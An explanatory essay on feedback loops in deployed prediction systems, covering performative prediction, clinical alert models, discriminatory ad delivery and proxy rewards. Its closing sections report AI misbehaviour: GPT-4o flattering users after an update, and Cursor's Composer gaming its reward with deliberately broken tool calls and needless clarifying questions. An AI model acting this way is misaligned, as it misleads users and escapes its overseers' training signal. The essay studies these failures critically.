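Each round multiplies the prediction's distance from the fixed point, α*f*∗/(1 + δ − β), by β/(1 + δ), so predictions converge when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Without the penalty (δ = 0), predictions converge slowly at β = 0.9, where the factor is 0.9, while at β = 1.2 each round adds more than the last. A penalty of δ = 0.5 lowers the factor for β = 1.2 to 0.8, so those predictions converge too. A negative β describes self-defeating predictions. Without the penalty, predictions at β = −0.5 go 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and approach 0.67, while at β = −1.2 they swing more and more widely.

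The penalty stabilizes the loop by making the model underestimate watch time. In the last column the model predicts 3.33 minutes, but people watch 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5 minutes. A platform that only ranks videos can still use these predictions, because if predictions influence every video equally, their order still follows the order of quality. But a bank setting an interest rate needs an accurate estimate of the risk itself.

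Hardt's other method, for ranking, rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size after every retraining. The predictions then converge to the right proportions for any positive β, though perhaps slowly. If clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, his bound guarantees only that the misalignment shrinks by about a tenth per round. Reducing it to a tenth of its initial level could therefore take 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly retraining.

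### Equal signals, unequal influence

Hardt's result changes when predictions influence some people more than others. Without a penalty, a prediction settles at the underlying signal multiplied by 1/(1 − β), where β is the strength of the prediction's influence on the outcome. The multiplier is 2 when β = 0.5 and 5 when β = 0.8.

Two groups of borrowers might have the same underlying default risk, 2 percentage points above the bank's average, but a higher interest rate raises defaults more in one group because its members have less saved. If β is 0.5 for the group with more savings and 0.8 for the other, the predictions settle at 4 and 10 points above average. Both are correct, since 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error in either group and might conclude that the second group is inherently riskier.

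Unequal influence can also reverse a ranking. Someone with an underlying excess risk of 4 points and a β of 0.5 ends up at 8, below the person who started at 2 and ended at 10. A penalty of δ = 0.5 reduces the multipliers to 1 and 1.43. This restores the correct order in this case and narrows the gap between the equal-risk groups without closing it, but the predictions are now too low for everyone.

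### Successful warnings that look like mistakes

In hospitals, a helpful prediction can distort the data used to train the next version of the model. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a patient whose history suggests a high risk of kidney injury. A doctor notices the risk and gives extra fluids, and the injury does not happen. The training data now link a high-risk history to a good outcome, and testing the model on more hospital records will not reveal the error.

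An alarm system does this on a larger scale. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without it, and staff save 4 of the 40. The hospital records 36 deteriorations and 64 apparent false alarms, although only 60 alarms were false. A new model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 36%. That is correct for patients who receive the care that follows an alarm, but too low for a doctor deciding whether a patient needs that care. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When an existing score guides treatment, a score that replaces it will be miscalibrated, meaning that its stated risks will not match actual frequencies.

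Self-fulfilling predictions also occur in medicine. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, making the prediction look correct in the records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this effect using data on 31,269 intensive-care cases with a death rate of about 10%. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, and a simulated clinician trusted the prediction, the researchers changed the record to a death before retraining the model.

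With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death) kept rising from its initial 20%. The AUC hardly changed. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who dies a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Because all patients' scores rose together, their ranking stayed roughly the same while more survivors crossed the threshold for a prediction of death.

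Adam and colleagues also found that the best way to update a model depended on whether there was feedback. Without feedback, a constantly updated model did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never changed, but with feedback the unchanged model did better. Refitting on the past year alone had worked best in an earlier study of ordinary drift, but was among the worst methods here because it discarded the older, cleaner records. The damage was considerably smaller when clinicians were sceptical of the model. The worst results rest on the extreme assumption that every false prediction clinicians trust leads to a death. Real patients sometimes survive a poor prognosis, and their survival would correct the record.

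### How much damage retraining does

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with far more data in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. According to HealthDay (2023), they used 130,000 critical-care admissions in two health systems, and the specificity of a model that predicts death fell by 9 to 39% after retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag as likely to die. If the drop is in percentage points, a model that wrongly flagged 200 of every 1,000 survivors before retraining would flag 290 to 590 afterwards.

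Vaid and colleagues also simulated hospitals that introduce one model after another, or several at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the models, which predicted kidney injury and death, could impair each other as well as themselves. For example, a kidney warning that leads to life-saving treatment also changes the data for the model that predicts deaths. Leaving a model unchanged is therefore not enough to protect it. None of the updating methods in the study worked in every situation.

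Simulation results depend heavily on how often an alert changes a patient's outcome, which researchers in Toronto tried to measure. St. Michael's Hospital introduced the CHARTwatch model there in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected the problem in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30 and disagreed in 34. Agreement was associated with further clinical action, so alerts that clinicians rejected probably changed care less.

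Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining CHARTwatch, using its real alerts and assuming that each alert had a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of saving the patient. The 10% setting was closest to what they had observed. They concluded that AUC would fall by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up and could reach almost 10% after five. They wanted this estimate to decide whether to retrain CHARTwatch at all.

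The Toronto figure looks much more reassuring than the one from Vaid and colleagues, but the two are based on different measures. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, false positives multiplied while AUC stayed flat, although the feedback there was self-fulfilling. A small loss of AUC therefore does not rule out a larger change in which patients trigger an alarm. A ward would learn more from the number of missed patients and false alarms at the threshold it uses.

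### Why accuracy is a poor warning sign

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can improve after release because the model is hurting patients. A hospital that relies on accuracy to detect problems could therefore miss the harm.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, based on how slowly their tumours grow. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones who benefited from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the old policy 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months, and that survival for fast tumours drops to 20% without treatment.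 If the groups are equally large, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to predict better even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

An alarm system that saves high-risk patients can instead lower its own AUC, because it makes their outcomes more like everyone else's. The same change in accuracy can thus mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on whom the hospital treats and what it did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive these rules for a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In that case, they also prove that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions, because a match at both times means that the new decisions did not change any group's risk.

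### Repairing the records, and the cost

Designers could keep outcomes altered by a model's predictions out of the model by never retraining it, but Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that clinical models can degrade substantially as their training data go stale. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to clean the data before retraining.

Colacci and colleagues tested removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved that patient. They report that this may reduce the bias, but it also discards useful records. In the example with 100 alarms, it would remove 64 patients to get rid of 4 misleading records. The other 60 are genuine false alarms that the model should learn from. The remaining 36 patients all deteriorated, so a model trained on them could greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients. Adam and colleagues also propose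 discarding suspect records, which would lose good data in a similar way.

The hospital can also withhold alarms from a randomly chosen comparison group, whose outcomes show what happens without the model's influence. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens) notes that evaluating a model on this group alone is unbiased but inefficient, because it ignores data from everyone who received the intervention.

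A larger comparison group gives a more precise estimate but exposes more patients to avoidable harm. Suppose 100 patients a year would deteriorate without alarms, and the hospital withholds alarms from a tenth of all patients. About 10 of the 100 will be in the comparison group. If the model identifies 7 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If alarms prevent one deterioration in ten, withholding them from this group also leads to about one avoidable deterioration a year. A group four times as large would halve the uncertainty but lead to about four. Such a trial is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the alarms help than after there is good evidence that they do. Adam and colleagues reject randomized predictions in clinics for a different reason. They argue that doctors would lose trust in a model that gave different predictions for two similar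 patients. The same objection applies to Farina and Perdomo's random mixture.

Hospitals can use statistical adjustment to monitor a model without withholding care, but this requires assumptions they cannot fully check. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid monitoring is possible if the hospital tracks performance among comparable patients and one of two other conditions holds. Either treatment must be as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, or any bias in who gets treated must stay constant over time. A doctor who treats someone because they look unwell, and doesn't record why, can violate the first condition, and growing trust in the model can violate the second. The study's simulations also examine how too much trust can delay the discovery that a model has deteriorated.

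All these methods need a record of which predictions reached staff and what staff then did. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Tracking is probably the least controversial remedy, but it can't by itself show what would have happened to a patient without an alarm.

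### Hardt's result and the fear of runaway loops

Hardt's theorem is compatible with the urn model of predictive policing, in which one area eventually received every patrol, because the stable signal enters the data differently in each. Hardt adds the signal to the model's influence, so some of it arrives whatever the model predicts. In the urn, the signal is the true crime rates, and patrols multiply it, so an area without patrols produces no records. When Ensign and colleagues added residents' reports, which arrive regardless of patrols, the loop settled about 3 percentage points from the correct split, much as Hardt's argument would suggest.

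A fresh supply of independent data also helps when language models are trained partly on their own output. Hardt shows that if each new training set is 90% model-generated text and 10% text from a high-quality source, the deviation from that source shrinks by a tenth each round. It shrinks far more slowly if developers keep all their old data and add new text in the same proportions each round. Halving the remaining deviation eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as they have already completed.

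Retraining therefore does not always create a runaway loop, even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. But Hardt's results are theorems about an idealized process, and three of their conditions often fail in the settings where people fear harm most. First, every kind of case must keep appearing in the data, but a town's residents disappear from a lender's data if it refuses them all. Second, outcomes must respond to predictions in a regular, roughly proportional way, but hospitals and schools often act at a cutoff. Third, predictions must influence different people's outcomes to a similar degree for the final ranking to be fair. A loop can also do harm without running away, as it does to the borrowers whose predicted risk settles at five times its underlying level.

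Developers can partly check which situation they are in by using Hardt's recursion to estimate β from three successive versions of a model. In the penalized example, the predictions go from 0.67 to 1.20 to 1.63. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ = 1.5 gives the correct β of 1.2. Estimating β separately for each group would reveal unequal influence before it has fully affected the predictions. However, the estimate assumes that nothing else changed between versions, so a new treatment protocol or a bad flu season would make it unreliable.

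## How ad delivery and ranking learn to discriminate from people's behaviour

Advertising platforms such as Facebook decide who sees an advertisement partly by predicting how likely each user is to respond to it. This hardly matters for a shoe advertisement, but people who never see a job advertisement are unlikely to apply. Researchers call it skew when a platform shows an advertisement to too many or too few members of a group, compared with the audience the advertiser targeted. They have mostly studied advertisements for jobs, housing and credit, where American law prohibits discrimination in advertising.

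### How an auction turns a small gap into a large one

Whenever a user opens a page with room for an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to pick the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

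The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the ad's text and image. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software controls every term.

Suppose an employer targets an ad at everyone, and the platform bids $1 per click for the employer. The platform predicts that 1.0% of women and 1.2% of men will click. Per 1,000 showings, the bid is then worth $10 for women and $12 for men, and the quality score adds $1 to each. The strongest rival's total value varies between auctions and is spread evenly over a range that is 20 cents higher for women than for men.

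| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Job advertisement's total value | $11.00 | $13.00 |
| Strongest rival's total value | $10.90 to $12.90 | $10.70 to $12.70 |
| Auctions won out of 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

Men make up 95% of the audience, although they are only a fifth more likely to click. Each auction has a single winner, so an ad with a slightly higher value can win nearly all of them. The difference in predicted click rates causes most of the skew in this example. The audience would still be 95% male if the ad faced the same rivals for men and women, but it would be 75% male if men and women both had a predicted click rate of 1.0%. In practice, predictions and rival bids also vary from person to person, which tends to make the split less extreme.

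The platform then learns from the clicks, nearly all of which come from men. It therefore gets little data that could correct an underestimate of how likely women are to click, much as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The platform may also apply what it learned to the next employer's advertisement.

### What changed Facebook's audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to test Facebook's delivery. They changed one feature at a time and kept the targeting the same. Facebook reported each audience's gender but not its race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list both race and address. They targeted white voters in one set of regions and Black voters in another, then inferred race from the region where Facebook showed the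 advertisement. They could not classify the roughly 10% of showings that fell outside these regions.

The image had by far the largest effect on the audience's gender mix. When the advertisements contained only a web link and a blank image, the audience was 48% male for a bodybuilding site and 40% male for a cosmetics site. Adding text and a headline made little difference. Once the researchers added a matching image, the bodybuilding audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female.

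Two further tests make it unlikely that the gender split arose because men and women reacted differently to the images and Facebook adapted during the campaign. When the researchers swapped the images after about six and a half hours, the split reversed within an hour, with no significant change in click rates. They also made images 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. Among all American users, stereotypically masculine images reached audiences that were about 60% male and feminine ones about 45% male, whether or not people could see the picture. Facebook's software was evidently classifying images automatically and predicting their appeal before anyone had responded. The tests do not show what data the software had learned from, though Facebook's documents describe predictions based on how users engage with advertisements.

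Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job to the same target audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. They ran five versions of each advertisement, four showing a person of a different race and gender and one showing nobody. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. For housing, the share of Black users ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the property, with little skew by gender. An unrelated advertisement that linked to Google also reached a largely Black audience, so comparing the housing advertisements with one another is better evidence of skew than how far any one of them was from an even split.

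Some of these differences are harmless. An advertisement for a list of country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for one about hip-hop was 13% white, and many users would probably consider that good service. The same process is harder to defend when it determines who sees job openings.

### Is it the price or the prediction?

An earlier experiment suggested that the cause was competition between advertisers. As Ali and colleagues describe it, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology and found that Facebook showed the advertisements to more men than women, even though women who saw them were more likely to click. Under the auction formula, that higher click rate should have favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so an advertiser with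 a modest budget reaches more men.

Ali and colleagues tested this by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. This supports the cost explanation, since an advertiser with more to spend can win more of the expensive auctions. An employer can therefore skew its audience just by choosing a small budget.

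Cost does not explain why the job advertisements reached different audiences, however. The lumber and cashier advertisements ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition. If only cost mattered, they should have reached similar audiences. Delivery therefore depends on both cost and the platform's predictions about who will want a job. These raise different questions of responsibility, because other advertisers' demand drives up the price of reaching women, whereas the platform itself makes the predictions.

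### Controlling for qualifications

A platform could reply that its software shows ads for lumber work to more men than women because more men are qualified for it. American employment law allows employers to prefer applicants with qualifications that a job actually requires, although it is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that addresses the platform's argument about qualifications.

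The researchers advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ in gender makeup. For example, delivery drivers for Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery service, need much the same qualifications, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's are mostly women. The researchers ran both advertisements at once, aimed at the same gender-balanced audience. If the platform chose whom to show them to based only on qualifications, the people who saw each advertisement should have had about the same gender split. On Facebook, the splits showed a statistically significant difference that qualifications could not justify.

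The same method found no such skew on LinkedIn. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding, because a test can miss a small effect and LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of the people they reached. Still, the contrast with Facebook suggests that a platform can deliver job advertisements without this skew.

The audit cannot establish why Facebook's software treated the two employers differently. Women may click more often on grocery-delivery jobs, perhaps because they know women who do that work. Software that predicted clicks accurately would then show the openings more often to the group that already holds most of the jobs, which would help keep the workforce divided by gender.

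### Why removing gender and race does not remove the skew

Withholding gender and race from the software may not prevent discrimination, because people's behaviour often carries much of the same information. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women follow a football page. Followers of either sex click on a certain job advertisement 1.4% of the time, and everyone else 1.0%. A model given only the list of followers will predict these rates correctly and treat a man and a woman with the same record identically. But if the advertisement wins only the auctions for followers, it reaches 600 men and 200 women, an audience that is 75% male.

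Restrictions on advertisers have a similar weakness. To settle several lawsuits in 2019, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target job, housing and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. It also offers tools that recommend an audience. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and the software identifies what they have in common and selects others like them. If most people on the list are men, their shared habits can lead the software to select more men. In an audit cited by Imana, Shen and colleagues, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found that two such tools, Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences, remained demographically biased despite the measures that one of the settlements required.

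### Ranking candidates by employers' clicks

A recruitment site that ranks candidates by how often employers click on them can learn a similar bias from those clicks. A hypothetical site has 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. Employers look at every profile in the top half of the list and at half of those in the bottom half. They click on 11% of the men's profiles they look at and 10% of the women's, perhaps out of slight prejudice.

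If the order is random at first, employers look at about 75 profiles in each group, and the men get 8.25 clicks while the women get 7.5. The site then moves the men to the top. In the next round, employers look at all 100 men but only 50 women, so the men get 11 clicks and the women get 5. The employers' 10% preference for men now looks like a 120% advantage, although neither the candidates nor the employers have changed.

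The site can correct for position by dividing clicks by the number of times employers looked at a profile, just as a police force can weight its records by how often it patrols an area. This removes the exaggeration and brings the rates back to 11% and 10%. The site still ranks every man above every woman, however, because the employers' original preference is still in the data.

### Meta's settlement and its correction system

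In 2022, Meta and the US Department of Justice settled allegations of discriminatory advertising, and Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who see an advertisement with the eligible audience, meaning active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. For each group, let *E* be its share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, and *D* its share of the showings of this one. The variance is

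½ × the sum of |*E* − *D*| over all groups.

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but get 60% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Moving a tenth of all showings from women to men would close the gap. Meta must keep the variance by gender within 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, and the variance by race within 10% for 81.0% of those advertisements.

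VRS measures the variance periodically while an advertisement runs and adjusts the bids to bring the shares closer. The component that decides whether to raise or lower bids doesn't receive any individual's gender or race. But Meta needs both to calculate the variance, so it uses the gender that people report and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. A platform that deleted this information could no longer detect the skew.

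Equal shares do not guarantee that anyone is better off. In the auction example, multiplying the bid for women by 1.2 raises the total value for women to $13, and the advertisement wins all 1,000 auctions in each group. Multiplying the bid for men by about 0.82 instead lowers the total value for men to $10.80, and the advertisement wins 50 auctions in each group. Both adjustments equalize the shares, but the second takes the advertisement away from 950 men without showing it to any more women. Imana, Shen and colleagues call this levelling down and point out that the settlement permits it.

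They identify two other gaps in the terms. Because the variance counts showings rather than people, an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but the external reviewer would struggle to rule it out, because the reviewer relies on data from Meta and runs no test advertisements.

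### What the correction achieved, and who paid

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS on real advertisements. Meta requires advertisers to label housing advertisements, and the label switches VRS on, so the researchers could not run a housing advertisement without VRS. They ran advertisements for other things, such as a hair product, golf and universities, with and without the housing label. They combined six advertisements with two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences to make 36 pairs. Each pair ran for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per advertisement.

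The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS. With VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was little to correct by gender, since 15 of the 18 advertisements were already below 5% without VRS. These figures probably overstate the effect of VRS somewhat. The researchers had no access to Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with VRS, which necessarily places those advertisements closer to the baseline. The hair-product results do not depend on that estimate. Without VRS, 60–65% of the people who saw this advertisement were Black, compared with 43–44% in all three audiences with the housing label.

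Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers gave the hair-product advertisement a job or credit label, its audience was still 55–60% Black. The test used only one product and three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version is considerably weaker.

VRS also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. For the hair product, both groups lost viewers in four of six comparisons, so levelling down occurred in practice as well as in theory.

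Much of this cost seems to come from Meta's design. The researchers also split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than a single campaign with VRS. Most advertisers could not do this because they don't know the race of the people they target, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes for VRS. Equal budgets do not guarantee that the ad is shown equally to each group, and the researchers offer the method only as evidence that cheaper corrections exist. Platforms can also build limits on disparities into a model's training.

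### Rulings in Europe

The American settlement does not protect job seekers in Europe. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* points out that it covers only housing advertisements and only users in the United States. The campaign group noticed skewed delivery of job advertisements in Britain in 2021, and later joined women's rights organisations in complaints to the Dutch and French equality bodies. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants, told Anadolu Agency that the group's tests used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with gender-neutral wording and images. The neutral images rule out a stereotyped picture as the cause of the skew, but the tests do not rule out differences in qualifications between occupations, which the Domino's and Instacart pair of advertisements was designed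 to exclude.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the Dutch complaint on 18 February 2025. It found that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination, which covers apparently neutral practices that put one group at a disadvantage (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). A platform can therefore be liable even if it never intended to treat women and men differently.

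France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements on 10 October 2025, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. The Defender recommended that Meta make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to describe its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was assessing its options. VRS would be an obvious measure, but the American evidence suggests that Meta would need to apply it to job advertisements as strictly as it does to housing.

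## Rewards that measure approval or engagement instead of benefit

Many adaptive systems learn from a proxy reward, a signal used in place of the benefit that matters because that benefit is slow or expensive to measure. For example, a recruitment site that ranks candidates by clicks treats each click as a sign that someone suits the job. A chatbot's developer can collect thumbs-up ratings within seconds, but would have to follow users for months to find out whether the advice helped them. Training on these ratings makes highly rated behaviour more common, including behaviour that people like but that does them no good.

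### How a proxy separates from its purpose

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply explains the flaw, and a flattering reply praises the plan. On scales from 0 to 1, the candid reply has a quality of 0.9 and an approval of 0.6, while the flattering reply has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The developer gives approval a weight of *w* and quality the rest:

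reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

The candid reply then earns 0.9 − 0.3*w*, and the flattering reply earns 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 0.45 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.55 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

The preferred reply changes once approval carries more than half the weight. A developer could raise that weight from 0 to 0.45 and see the candid reply score higher every time, then raise it to just over 0.5 and see the candid reply score lower, even though quality still makes up almost half of the reward.

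Proxies often work well at first, because clear and correct replies tend to please people. Suppose approval is the sum of quality and charm, which vary independently across replies, following bell curves of equal width. On average, choosing a reply with one more point of approval then gains half a point of quality. Once the model's answers are about as good as it can make them, it can gain more approval only through charm. If being charming means leaving out criticism, quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

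### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down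 ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment. Its account includes no results from retraining the model with one change removed, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an OpenAI model designer attributed unintended effects to the system message, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

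Before release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Expert testers who tried the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the update and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Given these favourable results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

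The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. Its thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns mostly reflect whether people like a reply. In the business-plan example, the flattering reply would score 0.9 on a test of approval alone, and the other reply would score 0.6.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

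OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

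In a brief published at the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law reported that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The brief also collects users' reports of harmful replies. ChatGPT reportedly praised one user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and insisted to another that they were a divine messenger. These reports show how bad individual replies could be, but they don't measure how common such replies were. The brief's gravest cases come from a New York Times investigation of ChatGPT, and the brief does not establish that this update caused them.

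### Cursor's retraining on live use

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on users' reactions far more often. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

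0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward based on this idea, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Acceptance is a fairly good proxy here because a programmer can judge a short suggestion immediately.

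Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training in March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
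2. It adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to catch any significant decline.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version, whose use supplies the data for the next cycle.

The company reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

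The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks where it would probably fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds on 20% of some type of task. A genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives no score. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely without discouraging broken calls, so broken calls become a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, they would then score −1, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

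The second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many questions. Jackson and colleagues write that, left unchecked, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

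Both shortcuts worked because the model got a neutral score for doing nothing. That score is appropriate in Tab because nobody asked for a suggestion. But a Composer user has asked for a change to the code, so a neutral score lets the model avoid the task. Agents can also learn such shortcuts through stored memories.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to notice?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that it also makes hacking harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

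This argument is reasonable for many coding tasks. If Composer makes a broken tool call, the user can see that the job isn't finished. But the argument depends on users noticing a failure and disliking it when they give feedback. A programmer may keep code that runs correctly but has a security hole, and the edit will still be rewarded as a success. Cursor says it discovered even the clarifying questions through monitoring rather than complaints.

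The argument fails where users like what harms them. A person who wants to hear that a reckless plan is brilliant will not report the flattery as a bug. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", but that condition is in doubt. What users want in the moment may also differ from what they would want with more information. In the GPT-4o trial, OpenAI received favourable feedback about a harmful change. Wider use helped the company recognize the problem within days, so live feedback can help detect harm, but by then the update had reached everyone.

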